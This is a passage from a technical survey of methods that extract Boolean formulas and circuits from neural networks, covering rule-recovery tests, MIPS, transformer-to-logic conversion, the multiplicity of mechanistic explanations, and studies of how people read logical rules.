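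These studies can't check whether their rules are the ones the models actually follow, because nobody knows the true rules. Sovrano avoids this problem by planting rules in five language models through hidden instructions. One rule makes a model write longer explanations of topics that are uncommon but have positive associations. Each model first scores thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as how common or controversial they are. Rule-finding programs then look for links between these scores and measurable properties of the model's explanations, such as their length.

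Each model had 14 planted links to find. Ordinary decision trees recovered none of them exactly. RuleFit, an established method, ranked the exact rule first for 31% of the links on average, and Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, did so for 57%. The hardest rules applied at scores of 1, 3 and 5 but not at 2 and 4, and RuleSHAP got only 40% of these right. It also returned more than 1,500 rules per model on average, which is a lot to read for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

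RuleSHAP found the exact rule much more often than RuleFit, but their top rules were almost equally good at predicting when a planted rule applied, scoring 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A surrogate can thus predict a model's behaviour well while naming the wrong conditions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly finds, for open language models that stand in for closed ones, that matching predictions don't imply that two models rely on the same parts of the input.

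Sovrano's test was also easier than a real audit in that the planted rules depended on the same 11 scores the programs received. A real hidden rule might depend on something nobody thought to score.

Small networks could provide a similar test of Boolformer. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) trains networks with 12 binary inputs to compute known formulas perfectly, then checks on all 4,096 inputs whether explanation methods give each variable the right importance. The same networks could be used to check whether Boolformer recovers the formulas. But because these networks make no mistakes, testing whether Boolformer explains the model rather than the data would also require networks with planted exceptions to their formulas.

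### Exact answers for small networks

For some networks, an auditor who has the weights doesn't need to sample. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) work with networks whose inputs and neuron outputs can only be 0 or 1. Like the nodes in TT-Sparse, each neuron outputs 1 when a weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold, so it computes a Boolean function. Shi and colleagues convert every neuron into a circuit, connect the circuits, and compile the whole into a more compact variant of a basic decision diagram. A basic decision diagram is a graph in which each node tests one input and the result determines which of two branches to follow, until the path ends in the output.

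One of Shi and colleagues' networks distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. Its diagram has 5,900 nodes and gives the same answer as the network for all 2^256 possible images. The diagram is too large for a person to understand, but a program can use it to answer questions about the network. For one image of a 0, the program found that as long as three particular white pixels stay white, the network answers 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers used this to draw an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0.

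They also compared two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s with similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%. The minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the network's answer, averaged over all possible images, was 11.77 for the first network but only 3.62 for the second.

Compilation works only for small networks. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the technique has handled networks with hundreds of inputs. A solver can handle larger ones by answering one question at a time without compiling the whole network. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver for networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. It determines whether any small change to an input alters the output, and a companion program estimates how many such changes exist. Both produce proofs that a separate program can check. The two programs gave fully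 certified answers to 99% of the benchmark's yes/no questions and 86% of its counting questions, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods.

A solver like this could also check a surrogate by searching for an input on which the network and Boolformer's formula disagree. If the network is small enough, the solver could either find such an input or prove that none exists. That would remove the uncertainty left by 300 random checks, but a language model with billions of weights is far too large for this approach.

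## Can formulas describe what happens inside a network?

Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity leaves out the steps between input and output. To describe those steps, a researcher can treat each part of the network as a small black box of its own:

1. Record the network's internal states on many inputs and translate them into bits.
2. Tabulate how the bits at one stage determine the bits at the next.
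3. Find a short formula for each output column of the table.

The third step is Boolformer's task. A large network could supply thousands of tables, enough to make a fast table-to-formula model worthwhile, but the systems below all use other minimisers. The first step is usually harder, because ordinary networks don't store their intermediate results as 0s and 1s.

### From a recurrent network to a program

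*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an early system that automates all three steps for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next.

One of their networks adds two binary numbers and receives one bit of each per step. Its hidden states, about 10,000 of them, form four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, which here are the latest bit of the sum and the carry, the 1 that a person doing the sum on paper takes over to the next column. Call these bits a and b, and call the two new input bits c and d. The table for the next state then has 16 rows, and MIPS reduces it to two rules:

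next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1

MIPS puts these rules into a Python loop, which produces the standard method for addition in hardware. Since the result is a program, Michaud and colleagues could use a verification tool to prove that it adds all binary numbers correctly, which testing alone can't establish.

The short rules depend partly on a well-chosen labelling of the clusters. The clusters come without labels, and there are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit strings to them. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. If the second bit meant "the sum bit differs from the carry" instead of "carry", the labelling would describe the same network just as accurately, but next a would become the parity of four bits instead of three, and its AND/OR/NOT formula would grow from 9 gates to 15.

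Trying every labelling quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Eight states can be labelled with three bits in 40,320 ways, and 16 states can be labelled with four bits in about 2 × 10^13 ways. This may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three inputs, which needs eight states, but not for the parity of the last four, which needs 16.

MIPS also simplifies the network before it looks for clusters. It searches for the smallest network with perfect test accuracy, then rewrites the weights in ways that don't change the outputs. Without the rewriting, the program for adding the last five numbers is full of constants such as 198 and 483, instead of just storing five numbers and adding them up. Some hidden states represent integers instead of bits. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can replace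 the values with 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For a Boolean table, MIPS considers only two candidates and keeps the shorter. One is a DNF. The other is a rule based on how many inputs are 1, which is available only if the order of the inputs doesn't matter. A nested formula could be shorter than both, so Boolformer could improve this step. But for a table with 16 rows, exact synthesis would be a more natural choice, since it can also prove that its result is the shortest.

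MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a solution had to be a program with 100% accuracy. On the 20 tasks whose data consist of bits, it solved 11. (GPT-4 Turbo, the language model that Michaud and colleagues used for comparison in January 2024, solved 30 of the 62 from examples.) They found two main reasons for the failures:

- Some hidden states don't fall cleanly into clusters, so a few rows of the table are wrong. A person can often still recognise the rule, but MIPS needs a perfect table. A formula finder that tolerates errors, as Boolformer's noisy version does for bits, might help here.
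- Some networks compute with quantities that vary continuously, for example when they keep track of which number has occurred most often. No table of bits or integers describes them exactly.

The benchmark favoured MIPS because Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task their networks hadn't learned perfectly. The networks were also tiny, with hidden states of at most 81 numbers.

### Turning attention into tables

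Li, Fan and colleagues convert much larger networks, which are transformers rather than recurrent networks. They start from two language models that they had trained to classify short texts, DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT-base. DistilGPT2 also has six blocks, each a group of layers that includes attention. The main task is to sort tweets into four emotions.

Attention is the main obstacle. An attention head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, then multiplies them to determine how much the first token should draw on the second. Earlier conversions could tabulate a product in which one factor was a fixed weight, but in attention both factors depend on the text.

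The solution is to make both factors very coarse. At each stage, every token has one of 80 states, and every word piece permanently belongs to one of 256 groups. The states and groups both come from clustering based on the network's internal vectors. In each head, a token's state determines a 4-bit query code, and its state and word group each determine a 4-bit key code. A query code and a key code have only 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, so a table of 256 whole-number scores can replace the multiplication.

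The circuit adds up the scores from two such tables, along with small adjustments for the tokens' positions. It then selects every token whose total is within 3 points of the highest and ignores the rest, whereas the original network gives each token a graded weight.

Next, the circuit checks whether each state and word group occurs at least once or at least twice among the selected tokens. With 12 heads, this takes 4,044 small counters per block. Rules of the form "if these conditions hold, move to this state" then give each token its next state. After the last block, the conditions that hold for one token (the last in DistilGPT2, the first in BERT) add whole-number votes for each emotion, and the circuit outputs the emotion with the highest total.

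The score tables have eight input bits, so Boolformer could take them as input. Li, Fan and colleagues instead use the Quine–McCluskey procedure to reduce them to exact minimal DNFs. For DistilGPT2, these DNFs contain about 109,000 literals, or 1,500 per head. Boolformer's nested formulas might be shorter, but it does badly on tables without structure, and there is no obvious reason why fitted scores should follow a simple rule. It couldn't handle the rules for the next state, because their conditions are drawn from thousands of candidates and Boolformer accepts at most 120 columns.

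### Rows that never occur

No dataset could contain every combination of thousands of conditions. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore use observed truth tables, which list only the input combinations that occur when the network runs on its training texts. For each output bit, the formula must give 1 on some of these rows and 0 on the others. Every other row is a don't-care, for which the formula may give either output.

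Suppose that a table has three inputs, x, y and z, and that only three of its eight rows ever occur:

| x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all the missing rows had to give 0, the formula would be x AND y AND NOT z. If they can give either value (don't-cares), y alone is enough. The formula x AND NOT z also fits, although it disagrees with y on four of the five missing rows. A minimiser chooses y because it is shorter, so its choice is not evidence that the network relies on y.

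Chip designers can safely use don't-cares when they can prove that a combination of inputs will never occur. Here, the only evidence is that the combination didn't occur in about 3,000 tweets. A new tweet may well produce it, and the circuit will then give whichever output made the formula shorter.

Li, Fan and colleagues also drop distinctions that make no difference later in the network. To find these, they convert the top block first and work downwards, at each stage merging states that the circuit above treats almost identically. After converting all six blocks, they refit the rules on the states that the circuit itself produces, because errors in the lower blocks can give the upper ones inputs that did not appear in the first fitting.

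### How much of the network does the circuit capture?

These are the results for new tweets, where agreement means fidelity to the original network.

| | DistilGPT2, accuracy | DistilGPT2, agreement | BERT, accuracy | BERT, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Circuit that compares scores | 67.7% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| Circuit that selects tokens by rules | 56.4% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
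| Word counts | 64.0% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 68.7% |

The last row is a "bag of words", a logistic regression that gives every word piece a weight and ignores word order. For DistilGPT2, the better circuit beats the bag of words by 3.7 points, about a third of the gap between the bag of words and the network. Agreement with the network matters more for an explanation, and there the gain is proportionally smaller. The bag of words disagrees with the network on 34.7% of tweets and the circuit on 29.0%, a reduction of only about a sixth.

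The second circuit also uses learned rules in place of the attention-score comparison, so every step before the final vote is a rule. It does worse than word counts on this task.

Logic may contribute little even to the better circuit's small lead. Li, Fan and colleagues explain its decision on the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. On this short tweet, the head behind the strongest votes selects every token, so its conditions only record which kinds of words are present. Two of the three strongest votes for sadness over joy come from word groups. One group contains "exhausted", "feel" and "alone", and the other contains "cry", "bad" and "lack". The third vote comes from a state that "exhausted" shares with "heart", "miss" and "lost". A model that only counted these groups could use much of the same evidence. Comparing the circuit with such a model would help separate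 the benefit of grouping words from that of attention and rules.

Grouping also accounts for much of the circuit's size. A table that gives each word piece its group and its starting state at each position takes up more than 99% of the DistilGPT2 circuit's storage. In one of the circuits, the rules for moving between states contain only 1,436 literals.

The results on four other text tasks are no stronger. The DistilGPT2 circuit averages 70.6%, compared with 68.6% for word counts. On two of the tasks, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), the circuit scores about 67%, while always giving the more common answer would score roughly 68% and 69%.

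The best evidence that the circuit captures more than word counts comes from tweets collected for other purposes, where it agrees with DistilGPT2 62.3% of the time, compared with 42.8% for word counts. Part of this lead probably comes from grouping too, because the circuit has a group for every word piece in the vocabulary, while the word counts contain no information about pieces that never appeared in training.

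In one run, fitting the circuit only to training tweets that DistilGPT2 gets right raised the circuit's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3%. It also made the circuit a slightly worse description of DistilGPT2, lowering agreement between the two from 72.0% to 71.0%.

The published averages also limit how many of the network's mistakes the circuit can reproduce. DistilGPT2 is wrong on 25.3% of the test tweets. The circuit agrees with the network 3.3 percentage points more often than it is correct, so the tweets on which both give the same wrong answer must outnumber those that only the circuit gets right by 3.3% of the test set. The two groups together make up at most 25.3% of the test set, so the shared wrong answers make up at most 14.3%, or 57% of the network's mistakes.

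Because the conversion runs from the top down, Li, Fan and colleagues could also test partly converted networks, in which the original lower blocks feed the new logic:

| Top blocks of DistilGPT2 converted | Agreement on tweet emotion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% |
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 82.3% |
| 4 | 78.6% |
| 5 | 74.6% |
| 6 | 71.1% |

After the first block, each further block adds about four points of error. Li, Fan and colleagues prove that the error of the whole circuit is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. This bound is reassuring if each part is nearly perfect, but much less so for a network with dozens of blocks that each add a few points.

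The circuit may still be useful as a replacement for the network. It needs no multiplications, and by the paper's estimate a programmable chip could run it in one to two microseconds per text, at least 180 times faster than the original network on a graphics card. A reader can also trace each of the circuit's decisions exactly, but these differ from DistilGPT2's on 29% of new tweets.

### Networks that are logic from the start

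Another option is to train a network that has to be a logical circuit, so nobody needs to extract one later. TT-Sparse takes a similar approach for tabular data. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) build a network in which each unit takes two inputs from the layer below and applies one of the 16 possible two-input gates. The weights set the probability of each choice, so training can adjust these probabilities gradually. After training, a program reads off a circuit by taking the most probable choices for each unit.

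These choices provably give a valid circuit, whatever the weights are. The proof covers the network's form, not the correctness of its answers, because it also holds for a network with random weights.

They also prove that for any Boolean function, a large enough network has weights that produce it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof essentially arranges the row-by-row DNF as a tree. For ten inputs, this tree can take 16,383 gates, even for a function like the comparator, which needs only 17. Functions that depend on very few of their inputs need far fewer gates. Neither proof guarantees that training will find the right weights.

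After training, the logical network reproduced the entire truth table for 97.1% of the functions. Ordinary networks, with about 370 to 1,150 parameters on average, did so for 98.7% to 99.9%. All the networks were tested on the same complete tables they were trained on, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they fill in missing rows.

Li, Kratsios and colleagues also propose a test of whether a network's units behave as bits. A unit passes if it takes at most two values across all possible inputs. Every unit of their own network passes by design. In the ordinary networks, only about 10% of units passed in the first hidden layer, and about 20% on average across all hidden layers. They write that this casts doubt on the ordinary networks' reasoning abilities.

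That conclusion goes too far, because a network can compute with logic even if its individual units fail. The ordinary networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For two bits x and y,

x XOR y = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1).

The first unit fails the test because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2, even though the two units together compute XOR exactly. Similarly, the two bits that MIPS found in the adding network are clusters of whole hidden states, so neither bit has to match a single unit. A unit that always outputs 0 passes, even though it is useless. A low score shows that a reader can't interpret the network one unit at a time, but there could still be logic spread over several units.

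A later paper by two members of the same team relies on exactly this kind of module. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, first learn a circuit from an incomplete truth table and then translate it into a ReLU network. Their method, MACCHIATO, works in rounds:

1. Compare observed rows that differ in a single input, and keep the few inputs whose changes most often change the output.
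2. Group the rows by those inputs and take the majority output in each group. Groups with no rows or a tie become don't-cares.
3. Run ESPRESSO on this smaller table.
4. Combine the new formula with the previous ones by XOR, so that it flips the answer wherever it outputs 1. Then repeat the process on the remaining errors.

The finished network has five layers after the input, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that it gives the same output as the circuit for every combination of 0s and 1s. Further training can break this match. The proof covers only the translation from circuit to network, so the circuit may still be wrong on truth-table rows that weren't used to produce it. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also derive a limit on that error, but it depends on conditions such as a clear gap between the inputs that matter most and the rest.

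The tests used random functions with 12 to 23 inputs, of which 6 to 15 affected the output. The method's average accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 99.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. It did best when 8 of 15 inputs mattered and each round could use eight inputs. Given 1,000 of the truth table's 32,768 rows, it reached 99.3%, compared with 83.9% for ESPRESSO on the whole table and 72.7% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth and width. But the ordinary network was more accurate than the method in seven of the eleven set-ups.

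One of those seven used the complete table for 20 inputs, about a million rows. Only eight inputs mattered, so removing the other twelve would have left a table of 256 rows that ESPRESSO could fit exactly. But each round of the method could use at most six inputs, and the certified network reached only 91.8% accuracy, while the ordinary network got everything right. The certified network makes these errors even though each of its modules provably computes its gate.

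## Does a short formula make a model understandable?

With a formula, an auditor can do things that are very difficult with a list of network weights. In the invented bank example, the full rule for approving a loan was

steady income AND (savings OR guarantor) AND NOT (over 65 AND recently widowed AND recently moved AND applied on paper).

The auditor can check each condition separately and have a program remove anything redundant. De Morgan's laws turn the rule for approval into one for refusal:

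NOT steady income OR (NOT savings AND NOT guarantor) OR (over 65 AND recently widowed AND recently moved AND applied on paper).

Any one of the three parts is enough for a refusal. Only the last part is true of a refused pensioner with an income and savings, so it is the complete reason for the decision, not an estimate of which features mattered most.

The auditor can also test the rule against a requirement, for example that age must never change a decision. A program goes through the 128 combinations of the other seven features, switches "over 65" on and off in each, and finds six combinations where the decision changes. If there are too many variables to try every combination, a SAT solver can look for a violation or prove that none exists.

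These answers are exact for the formula, but they hold for the bank's network only on inputs where the network and the formula agree. Even if the two agree on every input, there are reasons to doubt how much the auditor has understood.

### Different formulas for the same function

The eight correct candidates that d'Ascoli and colleagues got from Boolformer for the 2-bit comparator all had different structures. Structure can change the impression a formula makes, as in these two formulas, which were worked out by hand and are not Boolformer's own:

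(a₁ AND NOT b₁) OR ((a₁ OR NOT b₁) AND a₂ AND NOT b₂)

(a₁ OR NOT b₁) AND ((a₁ AND NOT b₁) OR (a₂ AND NOT b₂))

Both formulas output 1 on the same six of the 16 rows. The upper formula describes a tie-break, in which a is greater if its first bit is larger, or if its first bit is not smaller and its second bit is larger. The lower formula describes a veto, in which a's first bit must not be smaller and at least one of its bits must be larger. If the variables were facts about loan applicants, the upper formula would look like two routes to approval, and the lower like a strict requirement followed by a choice between two conditions.

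We can't choose between the two formulas by length, because both have five gates and no formula for this function has fewer. With b₂ fixed at 0, the function becomes "at least two of a₁, NOT b₁ and a₂", which takes four gates, and b₂ needs its own leaf, which adds a fifth. BoolXAI's AtLeast operator would allow a third description, in which at least two of a₁, NOT b₁ and (a₂ AND NOT b₂) must be true.

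This problem is fairly mild when the table is complete. Questions about the function itself, such as which inputs matter or which change would flip an output, have the same answer whichever formula the auditor uses. The auditor only has to avoid reading too much into how the formula is written. In Boolformer's mushroom formula, for example, the second mention of gill size suggests an interaction that doesn't exist.

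A standard form would remove the ambiguity, but it would usually be longer. Every function has exactly one complete list of prime implicants, so two people who started from different formulas would end up with the same list. The list has three terms for the 2-bit comparator and 31 for the 5-bit comparator.

When a truth table is missing rows, two formulas that fit the remaining rows equally well may compute different functions. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) lists six rules that BoolXAI learned from a bank's marketing records to predict which customers would subscribe to a product. All six have a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on subscribers and non-subscribers) between 85.5% and 86.3%.

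One rule selects customers if the call was long, it took place in March or April, the bank had contacted them recently, or employment was low. Another also selects customers if the call was long, but its other criteria are student status, a call in December, and low interest rates outside May. A marketing manager could draw different lessons from the two rules. Ordinary accuracy ranges from 78.0% to 85.1% across all six rules, so the least and most accurate must disagree on at least 7% of customers.

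### Different mechanisms for the same function

If engineers built the tie-break and the veto as chips, the two would have the same truth table but fail differently. If the gate for (a₁ OR NOT b₁) breaks and always outputs 0, the tie-break chip is wrong on two of the 16 rows, while the veto chip outputs 0 on every row and is wrong on six. Someone who wants to repair or modify the chip needs to know which design it uses, and the truth table doesn't show that.

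Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, look at internal states as well as outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is enough to single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which made it small enough to try every subnetwork. (The field calls these subnetworks circuits, although they consist of neurons, not gates.)

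Researchers found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fitted the neurons feeding into it. The subnetworks had 45,543 complete readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

A neuron can have several readings because someone has to decide which of its values count as 1. In the two-unit ReLU network for XOR, for example, the first unit outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Only the OR reading is compatible with this network's output, but a larger network allows more combinations.

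Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced those neurons' values with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed every test, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

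The ambiguity increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from formulas. No network had exactly one reading of its subnetworks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

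Many of the counted subnetworks are near-duplicates, since adding an idle connection to a working subnetwork produces another working one. Spare capacity also seems to raise the counts, because networks trained to compute several gates at once (up to four) had fewer explanations. But near-duplicates can't explain why two different formulas passed every test on the same network.

Stricter tests can rule out some false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. A alone reproduces the system's behaviour, and so does B alone, so choosing the smallest explanation still leaves two candidates. But if a researcher sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the system still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the explanation that contains only A predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes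 passes all such tests.

The problem also affects language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a proof that several subnetworks with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible subnetworks that some produce almost the same final numbers, and the small difference doesn't change the model's decision unless that decision is close. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families, and finds that alternatives are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low but less common when it is high. These results are compatible because the proof covers subnetworks anywhere in the model, while the experiment covers only subsets of a chosen group.

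Sometimes there may be no single mechanism to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that small changes in training can lead networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), and that one network may run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An auditor who wants to know which applicants the bank's network refuses can use any correct formula, so one that Boolformer fits to the network's outputs can help. That formula is little help to an engineer who wants to stop the refusals by editing neurons, because the engineer needs to know where and how the network computes them.

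The choice of analysis also matters when an explanation serves as formal evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and finds that the resulting subnetworks are not functionally interchangeable. A company could therefore file one explanation with a regulator when an equally defensible analysis would have produced a different one.

### What readers find difficult

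Formula size measures how long a formula is, not how much effort it takes to understand. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested how well people follow logical rules. Their 25 participants, recruited at MIT, each answered 60 questions about simulated agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Each question gave a situation and a rule, written as an indented list, and participants had to work out whether the agent would take a certain action. Some agents were designed to behave badly so that participants couldn't rely on common sense alone.

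Participants were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. Larger formulas took longer and made people less confident, but had no significant effect on accuracy. DNFs, which many researchers assume are the easiest to read, had no significant advantage on any measure. When asked about a formula nested four levels deep, participants called it slower to read but not too hard.

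This is encouraging for Boolformer, since nesting reduces the 5-bit comparator from 159 gates to 17. However, a study with 25 people could easily miss a modest difference between formats. Booth and colleagues also dropped two formats after a pilot study because the formulas they produced were so long that people were unwilling to engage with them.

Negating a whole group of conditions, as in "none of the following", seemed to cause mistakes. The statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.046, one of 24 tests), but 23 of the 25 participants said "none of" was particularly hard.

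Negation also slowed down professionals. Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, asked 205 software developers what short pieces of code would print. More negations generally meant more time, but where they stood mattered too. Developers took longer over

NOT (NOT p AND NOT q)

than over

(NOT NOT p) OR (NOT NOT q),

even though the latter has four negations instead of three. Both are equivalent to p OR q, and all three expressions have a formula size of one gate, because formula size ignores NOTs. That convention suits complexity theory but hides a real cost to readers. Baron's doctoral thesis describes another experiment, with 268 participants, in which the type and combination of negations affected both speed and accuracy.

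Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. They analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long, so their results describe people who could already use such rules.

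Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the response time, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same condition on several lines had no significant effect. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of naming it and referring back to it.

Formulas and circuits differ in a similar way, since only a circuit can refer back to an intermediate result. Lage and colleagues' findings suggest that a formula may be easier to read than a slightly smaller circuit. This can't hold at every size, though. For 64-bit parity, the 189-gate circuit is easier to read than the 4,095-gate formula.

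People found it hardest to judge whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. These questions took them about 9 to 21 seconds longer than questions where they had to give a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused loan applicant would want to ask this kind of question.

Software can help with most of these difficulties. A program can answer the applicant's question by changing one input at a time, and it can rewrite a formula to avoid awkward negations. Having many equivalent formulas is then an advantage, because the program can choose the one that people find easiest to read.

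But these experiments tested whether people could work out a rule's output, which is only part of understanding it. Someone could correctly evaluate the 17-gate comparator formula on all 1,024 rows without noticing that it compares two numbers. The participants didn't have to recognise what a rule was for, or use it to find a flaw in a trained model.

### Can you trust a formula from an opaque network?

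Boolformer is itself a black box. D'Ascoli and colleagues found some regularities in its attention maps. For a multiplier with four input bits, some heads produce chequerboard patterns, and many put most of their weight on the row 1111, which the researchers consider more informative than the others. But the maps spread weight over many pairs of rows, and the researchers don't trace how these patterns lead to a particular formula.

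This doesn't matter when the truth table is complete, because a user can check a formula against the table without knowing how Boolformer found it, just as anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

When Boolformer is given only a sample of a truth table, its formula can be checked only against the rows in that sample. If a user knows 300 rows of a ten-input table, each of the other 724 could be true or false, so 2^724 functions fit the data perfectly. Which of these Boolformer outputs depends on what it learned in training, and the user can't tell from the known rows whether it is a good choice.

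One of Boolformer's known errors is leaving the last variable out of an AND of eight. The resulting formula is wrong on only one of the truth table's 256 rows, so a check of 100 different rows chosen at random has a 61% chance of missing the error.

Testing the formula on fresh rows puts a bound on how often it can be wrong, but doesn't show where. A user could also run a different formula finder on the same sample. If it returns a formula that is as short and fits as well but disagrees with the first on unseen rows, the sample doesn't determine the answer, and the user needs more rows before drawing conclusions from either formula.

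### Putting the rule into words

A correct formula may still mean little to a bank manager if one of its conditions is "nr.employed <= 5076". To make such rules more accessible, BoolXLLM, which Cheng and colleagues built around BoolXAI, uses the language model GPT-5.2 to select the features, suggest cutoffs for numerical ones, and describe the finished rules in ordinary language. BoolXAI still searches for the rules, which is sensible because language models did poorly at finding Boolean rules in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

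On the bank's marketing data, GPT-5.2 discarded four of the 20 features, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 86%. It also rounded the cutoff for call length from 393 seconds to 400, which is easier to remember and did not reduce accuracy. Both changes add a little clarity, and the user can measure whether they make the predictions worse.

Choosing features by how relevant they sound is riskier in an audit. A language model might well discard "applied on paper" as irrelevant to a loan decision. No rule built from the remaining features could then describe exactly which pensioners the network refuses.

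The descriptions are the least reliable part. One of the rules predicts that a customer will subscribe if

call longer than 550 seconds OR last contacted at most 100 days ago OR month is March.

GPT-5.2's explanation adds that customers may have had more money in March, for example from tax refunds, and that the bank's marketing may have been more effective that month. Neither reason is in the rule, and BoolXAI had no data on tax refunds. Both reasons are guesses about why the pattern exists, but a reader could easily mistake them for part of the model.

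The explanation of an individual prediction has a similar problem. The customer's call lasted 141 seconds, and the bank had last contacted them six days before. GPT-5.2 correctly identifies the recent contact as the reason for the prediction, but also writes that the customer "will subscribe". A very similar rule, with two more conditions, was right about only 38% of the customers it selected.

Cheng and colleagues argue that basing the descriptions on an explicit rule keeps them faithful to the model, but they don't report checking the wording against the rule. They also didn't test whether the descriptions help people. They judged interpretability by the length of the rules, the readability of the cutoffs and their own assessment of clarity.

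Fixed phrases would be a safer way to put rules into words. For example, Booth and colleagues used a program that replaced OR with "one or more of" and moved each negation to its natural place in the sentence. The result is less fluent than GPT-5.2's prose, but it adds nothing to the rule. A language model could still suggest reasons for the pattern, as long as the user sees them separately, labelled as guesses.
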